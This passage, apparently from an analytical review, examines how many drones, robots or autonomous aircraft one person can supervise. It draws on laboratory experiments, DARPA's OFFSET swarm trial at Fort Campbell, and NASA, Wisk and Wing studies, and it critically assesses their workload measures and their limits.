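Every difference except the first was statistically significant. The cadets became 40 per cent slower at their top-priority task, while their performance at tank targeting, the third priority, did not change, so they weren't simply giving up the least important work. A more likely reason is that the images stayed in a queue until the cadet reached them, while the warning light had a deadline. The targeting scores alone would have suggested that five drones were no harder than three.

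The trials included no emergencies. Nelson and colleagues suspected that a fire on board or a missile strike might reduce the workable number of vehicles per operator to two or three.

Smaller and larger increases in the number of drones had broadly similar effects. In *Situation Awareness in Multiple UAV Control*, people made more errors and reported lower awareness with two drones than with one. Participants in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* found three drones relatively manageable and more than six challenging, partly because they had to manage interactions between the aircraft. Going from three drones to six raises the number of pairs that can interact from three to fifteen. The software reduced some of this work by letting participants group the drones into teams and manage each team's behaviour.

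One person may be able to supervise six drones without great strain if the task is simple enough. In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, Lim, Choi and Yang (2019) had 30 volunteers, with an average age of 23, each supervise six simulated drones that flew set routes by themselves. Whenever a drone entered a mission zone, the volunteer checked a photograph for a text box that stood in for a target, then clicked a button to report it, fire at it or move on. With a conventional display, the volunteers completed 95 per cent of their 170 missions in time and succeeded in 88 per cent. A display that showed countdowns and recommended which drone to handle next raised these figures to 97 and 90 per cent.

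Everyone in that experiment had six drones, so it can't show the maximum number one person can supervise. With the conventional display, about 20 of 170 missions failed. People ran out of time in only about eight of those. In the other twelve or so they gave wrong answers, even though recognising a target only required reading a label.

### Tracking awareness through the eyes

Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tried a less intrusive way to see whether people lose track of their drones. They put five professional military helicopter pilots in an attack-helicopter simulator at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. Instead of flying, the pilots assigned navigation, reconnaissance and attack tasks to drones, starting with one drone and ending with seven.

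The pilot occasionally received a message to look at a particular drone on the map, and cameras recorded how long the pilot's gaze took to reach it. A pilot who has lost track of the drone must search for it, which takes longer. Unlike freeze-and-ask probes, this method does not interrupt the task, but it measures only whether the pilot knows where the drones are, which is part of the first level of situation awareness.

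| Drones | Timed responses | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 seconds | 0.66 seconds |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 seconds | 0.40 seconds |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 seconds | 0.71 seconds |

Shillig and colleagues concluded that awareness seemed to drop once pilots had more than two drones, and that responses then became more variable. Their data only weakly support this. No difference was statistically significant, and pilots responded almost as fast with four drones as with two. Responses varied more with six or seven drones than with three or four, but they varied nearly as much with two drones as with six or seven. The researchers attributed a few very slow responses at two drones to inadequate training. That may be right, but the number of drones rose during the session, so the effect of extra drones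 is hard to separate from the effect of practice.

Recorded eye movements showed that when pilots lost track of a drone, they often looked first at a different one, frequently the one they had dealt with most recently. On this map the mistake delayed them by a fraction of a second, but with armed drones the same confusion could lead a pilot to send an order to the wrong aircraft.

### Why Porat's group stopped counting aircraft

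Porat's group tested the most aircraft, with one person supervising up to 20. Experienced operators could watch about 15 for faults. With one version of the display, they reported high workload and a feeling of losing control when the 17th aircraft appeared.

The limit of three aircraft for one operator running both missions and cameras was harder to raise. Tools that automated some of the camera work improved a lone operator's performance, but did not make a fourth aircraft manageable. Porat and colleagues had first asked how many aircraft one person could control, and therefore began to ask how a team should divide its missions.

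Giving each aircraft its own operator had drawbacks. In a comparison involving eight experienced operators, teams of three people with three drones missed 1 per cent of the vehicles entering or leaving a building, while lone operators with three drones and the extra tools missed 3 per cent. But the teams reported the same vehicle more than once 25 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for the lone operators, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of three and a half. Teams of four talked constantly and sent many duplicate reports.

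In a test with ground robots, the way the group divided the work mattered more than the number of vehicles. Three people each watched the cameras of five robots patrolling a fence, without driving any of them. They identified obstacles in 5 seconds on average and missed 4 per cent. When the same three people had to both drive and watch a single robot, they took 7 seconds and missed 6 per cent. Three people are too few to estimate the size of the difference reliably.

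Whether one operator or a team does better also depends on how much the tasks overlap. A team does better when the cameras cover unrelated places, but one operator can combine several views of the same area without having to explain anything to a colleague. This fits the earlier tests, in which a linked pair of drones helped operators follow a car but most operators could not cope with three unrelated feeds.

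A parallel study of similar urban missions also found less benefit from extra aircraft than the group had assumed. The first two drones contributed most, and any beyond the fourth added negligible coverage. Porat and colleagues settled on a flexible arrangement in which each operator normally controls two aircraft, takes a third when necessary, and supervises up to six if they cover related areas. To make handovers easier, they built a display that shows which aircraft has the best view of a target.

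Each operator could supervise more vehicles if they specialised in one job, such as fault monitoring. But most organisations, including armed forces, do not want operators who can do only one narrow part of a mission, partly because such operators may lack the skills they need when something goes wrong.

### Approving, vetoing and trusting the software

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared nine results from earlier experiments, in which the maximum number of vehicles per operator ranged from one to twelve. Software kept the vehicles stable in all of them. The maximums clustered around four or five when navigation was partly automated and the software needed the operator's approval for mission decisions. They reached eight to twelve only when the software could navigate entirely alone, or could carry out navigation or mission decisions unless the operator vetoed them.

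This trend is suggestive, but the reviewers assigned the automation levels themselves after the fact. Most of the original researchers also used expert judgement to decide what counted as acceptable performance, so the maximum numbers of vehicles are not based on a common standard.

The missile experiment shows that a high ratio does not require software that attacks by default. The reviewers classified the missiles as navigating by themselves, with a person still approving each mission decision. The operator could approve each one because new targets appeared at most once every two minutes. The same person could not give twelve drones as much attention if each proposed an attack every minute.

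Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared approval and veto in 2002. Their participants controlled up to four simulated drones in a target-finding task. They either did everything manually, used software that waited for their approval (management by consent), or used software that acted unless they objected in time (management by exception). Approval produced the best performance, the highest ratings of situation awareness and the most trust.

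Other experiments had different results. *Situation Awareness in Multiple UAV Control* found no significant difference between three styles of management with one or two drones. In Cummings and Mitchell's strike mission, predicted capacity fell least with the display whose automation fired unless the operator vetoed it. Workload may explain part of the difference in results. Requiring approval keeps the operator involved but takes time, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that performance under this arrangement can fall dramatically as workload rises.

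The comparison also depends on how often the software is right. Ruff's group found that performance fell when the decision aid became less reliable, especially when participants had more drones, and partly because they trusted it less. Dixon and Wickens found that unreliable automation limited how many drones a person could handle. They thought reliable automation could let one person fully control two small drones, but performance still fell as workload increased, even with perfect automation.

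Software errors reduce the number of drones one operator can supervise. Suppose software at the port proposes a solution whenever a drone needs help, and the operator takes 10 seconds to check it. With a neglect time of 240 seconds, fan-out is 240/10 + 1 = 25. If one proposal in five is wrong and takes another 30 seconds to correct, the average interaction time rises to 16 seconds and fan-out falls to 240/16 + 1 = 16.

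If the operator stops checking and clicks "accept", which takes 2 seconds, fan-out rises to 121, although a fifth of the solutions are wrong. Relying on software without checking it is called automation bias, and it can make an operator's capacity look much higher than it is.

Dunlap's tests with armed drones, summarised by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, show the same problem in an engagement task. Operators supervised four, six or eight drones. The drones' proposals were usually correct, and operators got used to accepting them automatically. At higher levels of automation, they attacked more objects that were not targets. The summary gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. The final design allowed four drones per operator.

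Nelson's experiment could have missed this kind of error. The cadets were supposed to reject a proposed route if it crossed a threat zone or another drone's path. But the published measure was how quickly they decided, so a cadet who accepted every route without looking would have scored very well.

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system showed how serious such errors can be. In automatic mode, the system gave operators about 15 seconds to veto a launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues describe false targets on the radar screen and operators who often lost track of aircraft, while Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also cite confusing displays and poor training. Automation bias was probably only part of the cause, since even operators who doubted the software had little time to check it.

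### Whether performance collapses

The table below brings the main experiments together. The dash marks a number of participants that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues do not report.

| Experiment | Task | Automation | Vehicles | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Guerlain | Redirecting missiles | Automatic flight; operator approves changes of target | 8, 12 or 16 | 42 Navy personnel | Performance fell at 16 |
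| Ruff and colleagues | Finding targets | Manual, approval or veto | Up to 4 | — | Approval worked best |
| Nelson and colleagues | Targeting, checking routes, identifying aircraft | Software proposes routes; operator approves | 3 or 5 | 24 cadets | Slower responses and more missed warnings with 5; targeting unchanged |
| Porat and colleagues | Monitoring for faults | Automatic warnings | 5 to 20 | 5 experienced operators | About 15 manageable |
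| Porat and colleagues | Running missions and cameras | Automated flight, some camera tools | 1 to 4 | Groups of 5 to 10 experienced operators | 3 at most |
| Lim and colleagues | Finding and attacking labelled targets | Drones follow set routes | 6 | 30 volunteers | 95–97% of missions completed |
| Shillig and colleagues | Assigning tasks and locating drones | Drones carry out assigned tasks | 1 to 7 | 5 military pilots | No significant change in gaze response |

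Nelson's cadets became slower and missed more warnings, but they kept working and found just as many tanks. "Collapse" is too strong a word for that, and for most of these results. The decline in the missile experiment looks more sudden, since performance held at 12 missiles and fell at 16. But with no tests at 13, 14 or 15, nobody can tell whether it fell suddenly or gradually.

Cummings and colleagues present the missile results as an example of the Yerkes–Dodson curve, in which performance is best at moderate workload and worse when workload is lower or higher. The experiment supports only the high-workload side of that curve, because no participant supervised just one or two missiles.

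The clearest collapse came in Porat's test with three unrelated video feeds, which seven of the ten operators abandoned. Even there, the number of tasks rose from one to three along with the number of drones.

Group averages can also hide sudden failures. If one person fails abruptly at 10 vehicles, another at 12 and a third at 14, their average performance declines gradually. To tell sudden failure from gradual decline, experimenters would have to add vehicles one at a time for each person, and repeat the test often enough to separate the effect of the number of vehicles from the effects of practice and fatigue.

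The small samples make the exact limits uncertain and findings of "no difference" particularly weak. A test with five pilots could easily miss a real loss of awareness. Using students as participants is a bigger problem for some tasks than for others. Nelson and colleagues argued that cadets without flying experience were suitable because a supervisor does not pilot the drones. That is reasonable for clicking on warning lights, but less so for deciding whether to attack. The Navy personnel and Porat's operators were closer to the people who would do the job.

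Short sessions probably overstate the limits. A cadet can concentrate harder for eight minutes than anyone can for a whole shift, and eight busy minutes leave little time to get bored. When Porat's operators monitored five drones with the original paper checklist, they found the work exhausting in less than an hour.

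## One commander and more than 100 robots: DARPA's OFFSET field trial

The laboratory tests stopped at about 20 vehicles, and in most of them the operator dealt with each vehicle separately. In November 2021, a research team put one person in charge of a swarm several times that size at the US Army's Fort Campbell. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise such a swarm. The top figure in the published range, 100, comes from their study.

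The exercise was the last in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme to develop swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for use in cities. The contractor Raytheon BBN led the CCAST team, which included Oregon State University and the company SIFT. Its robots were small multi-rotor drones and wheeled rovers that cost between $750 and $3,900 each. They had to search a mock town for clues, find a "high-value target" and secure it.

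DARPA had put up printed tags, similar to QR codes, to represent entrances, civilians, bombs and enemies. Some tags had Bluetooth beacons that could "neutralise" a robot that came too close. A neutralised drone flew back to the launch area and stayed out of the mission until a "medic", a team member carrying a Bluetooth device, revived it.

### How the commander gave orders

The commander worked indoors in a virtual-reality headset and could hear the drones take off but not see them. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge and reach into with two hand controllers. Pointing at a robot brought up its battery level, equipment, current task and planned route.

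The team did much of the planning before the shift, writing a mission plan in several phases that it could test in simulation. The commander then loaded the plan and triggered each phase with a virtual button. For anything the plan didn't cover, the commander had a menu of ready-made tactics, such as searching a building or cordoning it off. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares these tactics to the plays that an American football quarterback selects and adjusts.

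Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, describe what happened when the commander ordered a building search:

1. A central program, the dispatcher, picked four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. It chose the nearest free drones with the right equipment.
2. Each drone climbed, planned its own route and flew to the building.
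3. The four wall drones descended, sometimes to within five metres of the ground, and looked for tags.
4. The drones returned to the spots they had taken off from. If a battery ran low during a task, the software could send a replacement.

The commander could also name the individual vehicles for a tactic, which gave more control but took longer.

### One order for many vehicles

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) explains why these orders matter so much, using computer scientists' notation for how work grows with the size of a problem. If the operator has to attend to each of n robots in turn, effort grows in proportion to n, written O(n). If one command covers the whole group, effort stays the same whatever the group's size, written O(1). Effort can also grow faster than the number of robots when they depend on each other but can't coordinate by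 themselves. *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* (Sycara and Lewis) gives the example of two robots pushing a box, where each time the operator corrects one robot, the other needs correcting too.

Suppose the operator at the river port wants five drones to search each of ten warehouses. Picking every drone by hand takes 50 choices. Leaving the choice to a dispatcher takes ten orders, and triggering a prepared plan takes one. If each warehouse needed ten drones, picking by hand would take 100 choices, but the number of orders for the other two methods would stay the same.

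Experiments with simpler swarms fit this account. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) describes research in which workload did not change significantly with swarm size when people commanded the group as a whole. At Fort Campbell, one commander prepared a single order for nearly 60 vehicles. Adams says that triggering a mission plan caused no visible change in workload, but preparing a tactic by hand caused a spike that faded once the commander issued the tactic.

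The reduction in workload disappears when the commander has to think about individual robots again. This happened when the dispatcher began to mix real and simulated drones in the same tasks, and one commander had to pick out only the simulated ones. A mistake could have launched a real drone near the safety crew. That commander reported feeling "red lined" at these times. One of the two commanders described being "stuck in the mud" and having no attention left for the wider mission whenever they couldn't rely on automatic selection.

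Dividing the swarm also brings back some of the effort. According to Kolling and colleagues, an operator with k separate groups must manage at least k things, and more if the groups interfere with each other. Some tasks cannot be handled by group. Kolling and colleagues class the authorisation of weapons release as O(n), because the operator must authenticate each release in turn. Sycara and Lewis put target approval in the same class, and a synchronised attack in the class where effort grows fastest.

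### Leaving the swarm time to settle

The neglect-time model assumes that a robot does worse the longer its operator ignores it. A swarm may do better if left alone for a while, because its members need time to coordinate after an order. Researchers call this neglect benevolence.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues had 21 people steer a swarm of 40 simulated robots to find hidden targets. When a participant sent a new direction, each robot received it with a random error. The robots then corrected these errors by repeatedly averaging their headings with those of their neighbours. A participant who sent another direction too soon introduced new errors before the old ones had gone. This mattered because a target counted as found only if six robots detected it at the same time.

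Each participant searched once without a delay and once with a delay of ten seconds in each direction, so the result of an order took 20 seconds to appear. A third search kept the delay but added a display that predicted the robots' positions. With the delay alone, people waited and sent about 18 direction commands instead of 28. The swarm held together better, scoring 0.111 instead of 0.084 on a measure of connectedness. Participants also found fewer targets, an average of 16.7 instead of 19.9.

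Waiting therefore helped the swarm stay together, but this experiment doesn't show that it helped people find more targets, since the delay made the search harder. The general idea that waiting can help has stronger support. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that for one class of systems an order can work better if it comes later, and shows how to calculate the best moment. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports that people can learn to approximate that moment.

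When dozens of CCAST drones took off together, many blocked each other's routes. The software usually cleared these blockages itself, so commanders had reason to wait before stepping in. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander started giving orders to clear the blockages earlier than usual. Brown and Adams found that 195 of the blockages in the first hour lasted less than 30 seconds. When they ran the same plan in simulation with no commander, an average of 203 blockages cleared within 30 seconds. The comparison isn't exact, because enemies neutralised many of the real drones and none of the simulated ones, but it suggests that some of the commander's extra work was unnecessary.

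Waiting is no option for an order to stop an attack, even if the swarm is still carrying out the previous order.

### A workload estimate every five seconds

Adams and colleagues wanted to measure the commanders' workload from minute to minute. Their algorithm divides workload into cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical components. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded the commander's voice, and a meter recorded the noise in the room.

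The algorithm takes 30 seconds of readings at a time and calculates their average, how much they vary and whether they are rising or falling. A separate neural network estimates each component from these figures. The algorithm then combines the components, weighted equally, into an overall score, which it updates every five seconds. A score of 60 or above counts as overload, 25 or below as underload, and anything in between as normal. The thresholds and the networks' training data came from an earlier laboratory task in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft.

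Some components were missing at Fort Campbell, so the researchers filled the gaps with average values from a computer model of that earlier task. They calculated the overall score as

$$W = 100 \times \frac{R + M}{70.4}$$

where R is the raw score from the measured components, M is the average contribution of the missing ones and 70.4 is the highest score in the model. M stays the same whatever the commander is doing. If vision is missing, a commander who is frantically searching the map gets the same visual score as one who is staring at an empty street.

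About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate each component of workload, as well as stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7. These ratings were usually lower than the algorithm's estimates. Overall workload averaged 33 out of 100 by the commander's ratings and 47 by the algorithm's. Peaks in workload could also go unrated, as on 17 November, when the experimenter skipped a rating because of a distraction just as the estimated workload went into overload.

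### How 3 per cent can be "frequent"

Adams and colleagues report that 3.2 per cent of 12,181 usable workload estimates showed overload, yet they write in their abstract that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both descriptions are fair. The 377 overload estimates (more precisely 3.1 per cent), at five seconds each, add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours, but they came in short bursts spread over eight of the twelve shifts.

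The table gives the number of vehicles announced at the briefing before each shift, which was often more than the number that moved.

| Shift, November 2021 | Physical vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Overload estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | 0 | 80 | 5 of 574 | 0.9% |
| 11th, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 72 of 761 | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30 | 0 | 26 | 0 of 401 | 0% |
| 11th, 18:00 | 0 | 17, then 93 | 0 of 234 | 0% |
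| 12th, 08:30 | 55 | 25 | 35 of 1,076 | 3.3% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 25 of 1,123 | 2.2% |
| 14th, 08:00 | 86 or 93 (figures conflict) | up to 118 | 12 of 2,217 | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 127 of 1,648 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | 118, later 81 | up to 125 | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0 of 757 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 25 of 1,094 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 (two commanders) | 140 | 50 | 0 of 1,046 | 0% |

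Overload doesn't rise and fall with the number of vehicles. The highest share of overload came in a shift with only 26 simulated robots, and the next shift, with the same number, had none. Adams and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their minute-by-minute analysis covers only three other shifts.

In those three shifts, workload often peaked when the commander was trying to find out what was going on. On 16 November it reached its maximum of 70.2 at seven minutes after launch, as the commander worked out which drones were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their task or been neutralised. The longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and came while the commander was trying to count the vehicles that were still active and those that needed new batteries.

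The longest overload of the exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, on 17 November. The radio network had failed repeatedly and the commander was struggling to issue orders to about 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, drones of one type began to fall out of the sky. Workload rose again as the commander tried to call back the rest.

An average over all shifts understates the commander's peak workload because it includes time when little was flying. Network failures kept every vehicle on the ground for the first 38 minutes of the 17 November shift. During the visitors' 35 minutes on 16 November, when the team was trying to keep as many robots moving as possible, 16 per cent of estimates showed overload. After the visitors left, the share dropped to under 5 per cent. Nervousness about performing for the visitors probably caused some of the overload,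 since the commander had given stress the highest possible rating about 15 minutes before the start.

### How many robots one person really had

Published descriptions of the swarm's size differ. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* mentions up to 250 vehicles deployed simultaneously. That was the programme's target, but Brown and Adams put the team's entire physical fleet at 183 robots (139 drones and 44 rovers). The size also depends on whether one counts every robot in the fleet, those placed in the launch area or those sent on a mission.

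On 16 November the team placed 91 physical robots in the launch area, and one commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in total, though not necessarily all at once. Drone batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and enemies neutralised so many drones that most were back in the launch area after a quarter of an hour.

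On 17 November one commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at the same time, but they were all simulated and didn't block each other or crash. On 18 November two commanders shared the largest physical swarm, which had 140 robots in the launch area, and sent out 110 vehicles.

The table's zero for that last shift is misleading because the researchers collected data from only one of the two commanders, who said that sharing the work had lowered the load. The other commander, who triggered the mission plan, felt that the load had risen, partly because they had to talk to a colleague and work out who had caused what near the boundary between their areas.

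The best-supported claim is therefore that one trained person could launch and redirect several dozen physical robots, and more than 100 when some or all of them were simulated. This is far more than anyone managed in the laboratory tests, but the trial can't show where the limit lies because nobody varied the number of vehicles while keeping everything else the same. The task, weather, equipment and commander all changed between shifts.

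*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that varied the number of drones in a much simpler task. In total, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and had to name the colour of the one drone that vanished in each clip. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight drones at once, accuracy fell below that of people who had just seen a swarm of the same size. Accuracy improved when the swarm shrank by eight.

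Workload also depended on what people had just seen. After a small reduction in swarm size, people tended to report more effort than if the swarm had been that small all along. This effect disappeared after large jumps in size, and participants described sudden increases as stressful. At Fort Campbell the number of active robots rose and fell by dozens as drones launched, lost their batteries or met an enemy, so a single figure for the swarm's size may leave out part of what made the work hard. As Hunt and colleagues point out, a real system could report a missing drone automatically. Their task is therefore a test of attention rather than a model of the commander's job.

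### Two expert commanders and a large supporting team

Both commanders had worked on the project for four years and helped develop the system. They used the virtual-reality interface for three to eight hours a week. Their knowledge of how the route planner behaved, for example, helped them guess why a rover had taken a strange path. A soldier with a few weeks of training might manage fewer robots, or might do just as well if the developers fixed the faults first. Two commanders are too few to settle the question, and one of them accounted for 263 of the 377 overload estimates, although this person also had the two most troublesome shifts outdoors.

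The commander was the only person giving orders to the swarm, but many others supported the operation. Safety spotters watched the field, and other team members set up the dispatcher, carried the medic's device and changed drone batteries by hand. A team leader sometimes told the commander which building to search next, and both commanders said these conversations added to their workload. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the programme that divided the work into five roles. A "swarm commander" set the objectives and adjusted the plan, while a separate operator gave the swarm its orders.

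The sensors had problems too. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual component came from the model in every shift. One commander considered vision the largest part of the workload, at 35 per cent. The noise meter broke down in every shift, and in the five shifts with usable readings, only 22 per cent of the data points were good. The researchers replaced the bad readings with random values close to the average. Noise was also used in the cognitive estimate, so the faulty noise data affected two of the five workload components. Speech data were missing from several shifts.

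These gaps probably hid some visual overload, but the algorithm can also overstate workload by mistaking stress for physical effort. During the long overload on 16 November, it estimated the commander's physical workload at 63, although the commander wasn't moving nearly enough to justify that. A realistic figure would probably have brought the overall score below 60.

The algorithm never detected underload, but this is weak evidence that the commanders were never bored. On 18 November, one commander spent several minutes only waiting for the other to launch the plan, and the algorithm scored those minutes at about 35, well inside the normal range. A rule that relied on live workload monitoring would need sensors that can at least recognise an idle operator.

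### Awareness and decisions to attack

Adams and colleagues measured workload, stress and fatigue, but not situation awareness. A normal workload doesn't show that an operator has good situation awareness, because a problem they have overlooked doesn't add to their workload.

Awareness seems to have been poor at times. Robots lost contact behind buildings and had no connection inside them. In one shift, the robots' position reports arrived at least half a minute late, long enough for a drone flying at 10 metres a second to cover 300 metres. The commander, who said afterwards "We were flying blind," knew the map was wrong but kept giving orders.

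Group displays may make this harder to spot. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guided a swarm just as well when they saw only its centre and average direction as when they saw every robot. This suggests that such a display could work for moving a swarm across the port, but it wouldn't reveal a single stray drone.

The trial offers even less evidence about engagement decisions. The robots "neutralised" enemies, and some fortified targets required several robots to act at the same time. On 18 November a commander ordered five drones to attack one of these targets, and only one took off. Commanders also found it laborious to manoeuvre robots into precise positions. These were difficulties in carrying out an attack, but DARPA had already decided whom to attack by marking the enemies with printed tags. When a camera read a tag, the software looked up its number and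 put the matching symbol on the map.

A white van at the port carries no such tag, so the operator would need to look at it. CCAST's commanders could hardly have done so, because the team had found live video of little use outdoors in earlier exercises. The pictures were poor, the network had too little capacity and the drones often lost contact. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the commander's workload, as would software that sometimes misidentified objects.

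## Delivery drones and air taxis: supervising aircraft that rarely need help

A delivery drone usually picks up a parcel, flies to an address, drops it off and returns without any help, and its supervisor has no targets to identify. The air taxis now in development would also fly themselves, with a supervisor on the ground instead of a pilot on board. Such aircraft should allow high ratios, though NASA researchers reportedly see problems above four aircraft per person. By contrast, pilots at a delivery company supervised an average of 76 simulated drones without apparent strain.

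### Where the limit of four comes from

The lower figure comes from NASA's Langley Research Center, which worked with the Florida Institute of Technology. Aerospace America reports that the researchers first flew five real drones at once through departures, loops and arrivals at a mock airport for air taxis, with each supervisor watching only one drone. In later simulations, supervisors monitored several aircraft and commented on the display. The researchers also asked operators about still mock-ups of a screen showing up to ten aircraft.

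Operators said that monitoring ten aircraft would leave them much less attention for everything else at the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display. The limit of four comes from an audience member's summary, which makes the finding sound like a limit on people, although much of it concerned the display. Florida Tech describes its part of the work as user-centred design of a control station. The quoted evidence is operators' opinions of the mock-ups, not how many warnings they missed, and comparing four aircraft with ten doesn't show whether one person could supervise five to nine.

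Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues (2023), in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, describe earlier tests of the Langley software. Six of the centre's own operators each made 17 simulated flights, and seven operators took part in flights with real drones. They loaded flight plans, launched the aircraft, coordinated departure times and watched the software steer around traffic and closed airspace. Sometimes they had to order an emergency landing. The main measure was an 18-question survey of the software's usability. Each operator had only one aircraft, so the tests did not measure how many one person can supervise. They do show the kind of job the researchers had in mind, in which the operator looks after each flight individually. The small drones stood in for larger aircraft such as air taxis.

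Monk, Rorie and colleagues at another NASA centre, Ames, measured performance directly in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. They had 15 active-duty drone pilots fly one, three and five simulated Reapers at a time in busy Californian airspace. In each 40-minute session the pilots sent aircraft to circle points on a map for four or five minutes, talked to air traffic control and avoided other traffic. Software sounded an alarm when another aircraft came too near and marked the safe headings, but the pilot had to choose one and send the command.

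| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which the pilot failed to keep a safe distance | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time before sending an aircraft back to its route | 46 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Unnecessary circling after each task | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Tasks completed per session | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Performance barely declined on collision avoidance, which had an alarm, but fell sharply on tasks that relied on the pilot's memory. No alarm sounded when a conflict was over or an aircraft had circled for long enough, and pilots with five aircraft overran by more than three and a half minutes on average. The pilots said they could comfortably manage about three aircraft at most. They completed the most tasks with five, though, so an operator who cares about total output might still choose five.

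Air-taxi developers are planning for similar numbers. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, wants one supervisor for every three aircraft. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that Wisk and NASA simulated this ratio with air traffic controllers using their existing tools. According to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, the partners measured response times, task delays, situation awareness and workload on routes around the San Francisco Bay Area. Aerospace Testing International presents the result as showing that one person can manage three aircraft among conventional traffic. But Wisk had already chosen three as its target, and testing that ratio alone can't show whether a supervisor could manage four or six.

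### One pilot and 76 delivery drones

The much higher figure comes from Wing, a delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested Wing's pilots on a simulation of its service around Dallas and Fort Worth. (Julie Adams also led the workload study of DARPA's 100-robot trial.) Seven pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one pilot's results because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six had supervised drones for about three years on average.

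Each pilot worked two 60-minute trials on the same day. In the first, about 30 drones were in the air at any time. Three of the pilots had drones flying from 10 launch sites, and the other three had 24 sites. In the second, all six pilots had 24 launch sites and an average of 76 drones, with a peak of 96. Every trial had the same six ten-minute parts. Three were routine, separated by an encounter with one crewed aircraft and then an encounter with two. In the last part, the pilot received a weather report that should have made them stop deliveries.

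Wing's software assigned the orders and flew the drones, so in practice the pilot only had to decide whether to pause the service. This was true with 30 drones and with 90. A pause stopped new departures, while drones already in the air finished their deliveries and came home. Wing's pilots can also order drones to land immediately, but they rarely do, and the researchers left this option out.

The researchers used an algorithm like the one in the DARPA trial to estimate workload from body sensors and eye-tracking glasses. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and a score below 20 as underload.

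| | 10 sites, small fleet | 24 sites, small fleet | 24 sites, large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Viewing time on the map of crewed aircraft | 53% | 55% | 60% |
| Viewing time on the display of Wing's drones | 22% | 20% | 18% |

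The last two rows largely explain the others. The pilots spent most of their time looking at crewed aircraft that might come near the fleet, and about a fifth looking at the fleet itself. Adding drones doesn't add crewed aircraft to watch. When the number of drones more than doubled, the pilots looked at the drones slightly less.

The encounters had small effects. During the ten minutes with one crewed aircraft, pilots clicked on or consulted something 53 times on average, compared with 37 times in a routine part. Their workload rose a little, by about the same amount with either fleet size. With two crewed aircraft, the larger fleet added to workload towards the end, but this effect accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in workload. Pilots with 24 launch sites made nearly twice as many clicks as those with 10, without a matching increase in workload. Each group had three pilots,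 so the difference in clicks could come from the habits of one or two people.

Adams and colleagues go too far when they write that these results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. Every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice with the same sequence of events, and many said the first trial had felt harder because they didn't know what to expect. Practice may have cancelled out some extra work from the larger fleet. The pilots also didn't have to talk to staff at the launch sites, as they would on a normal shift. This omission is serious if communication affects workload more than the number of aircraft does, as a NASA working group heard in 2025.

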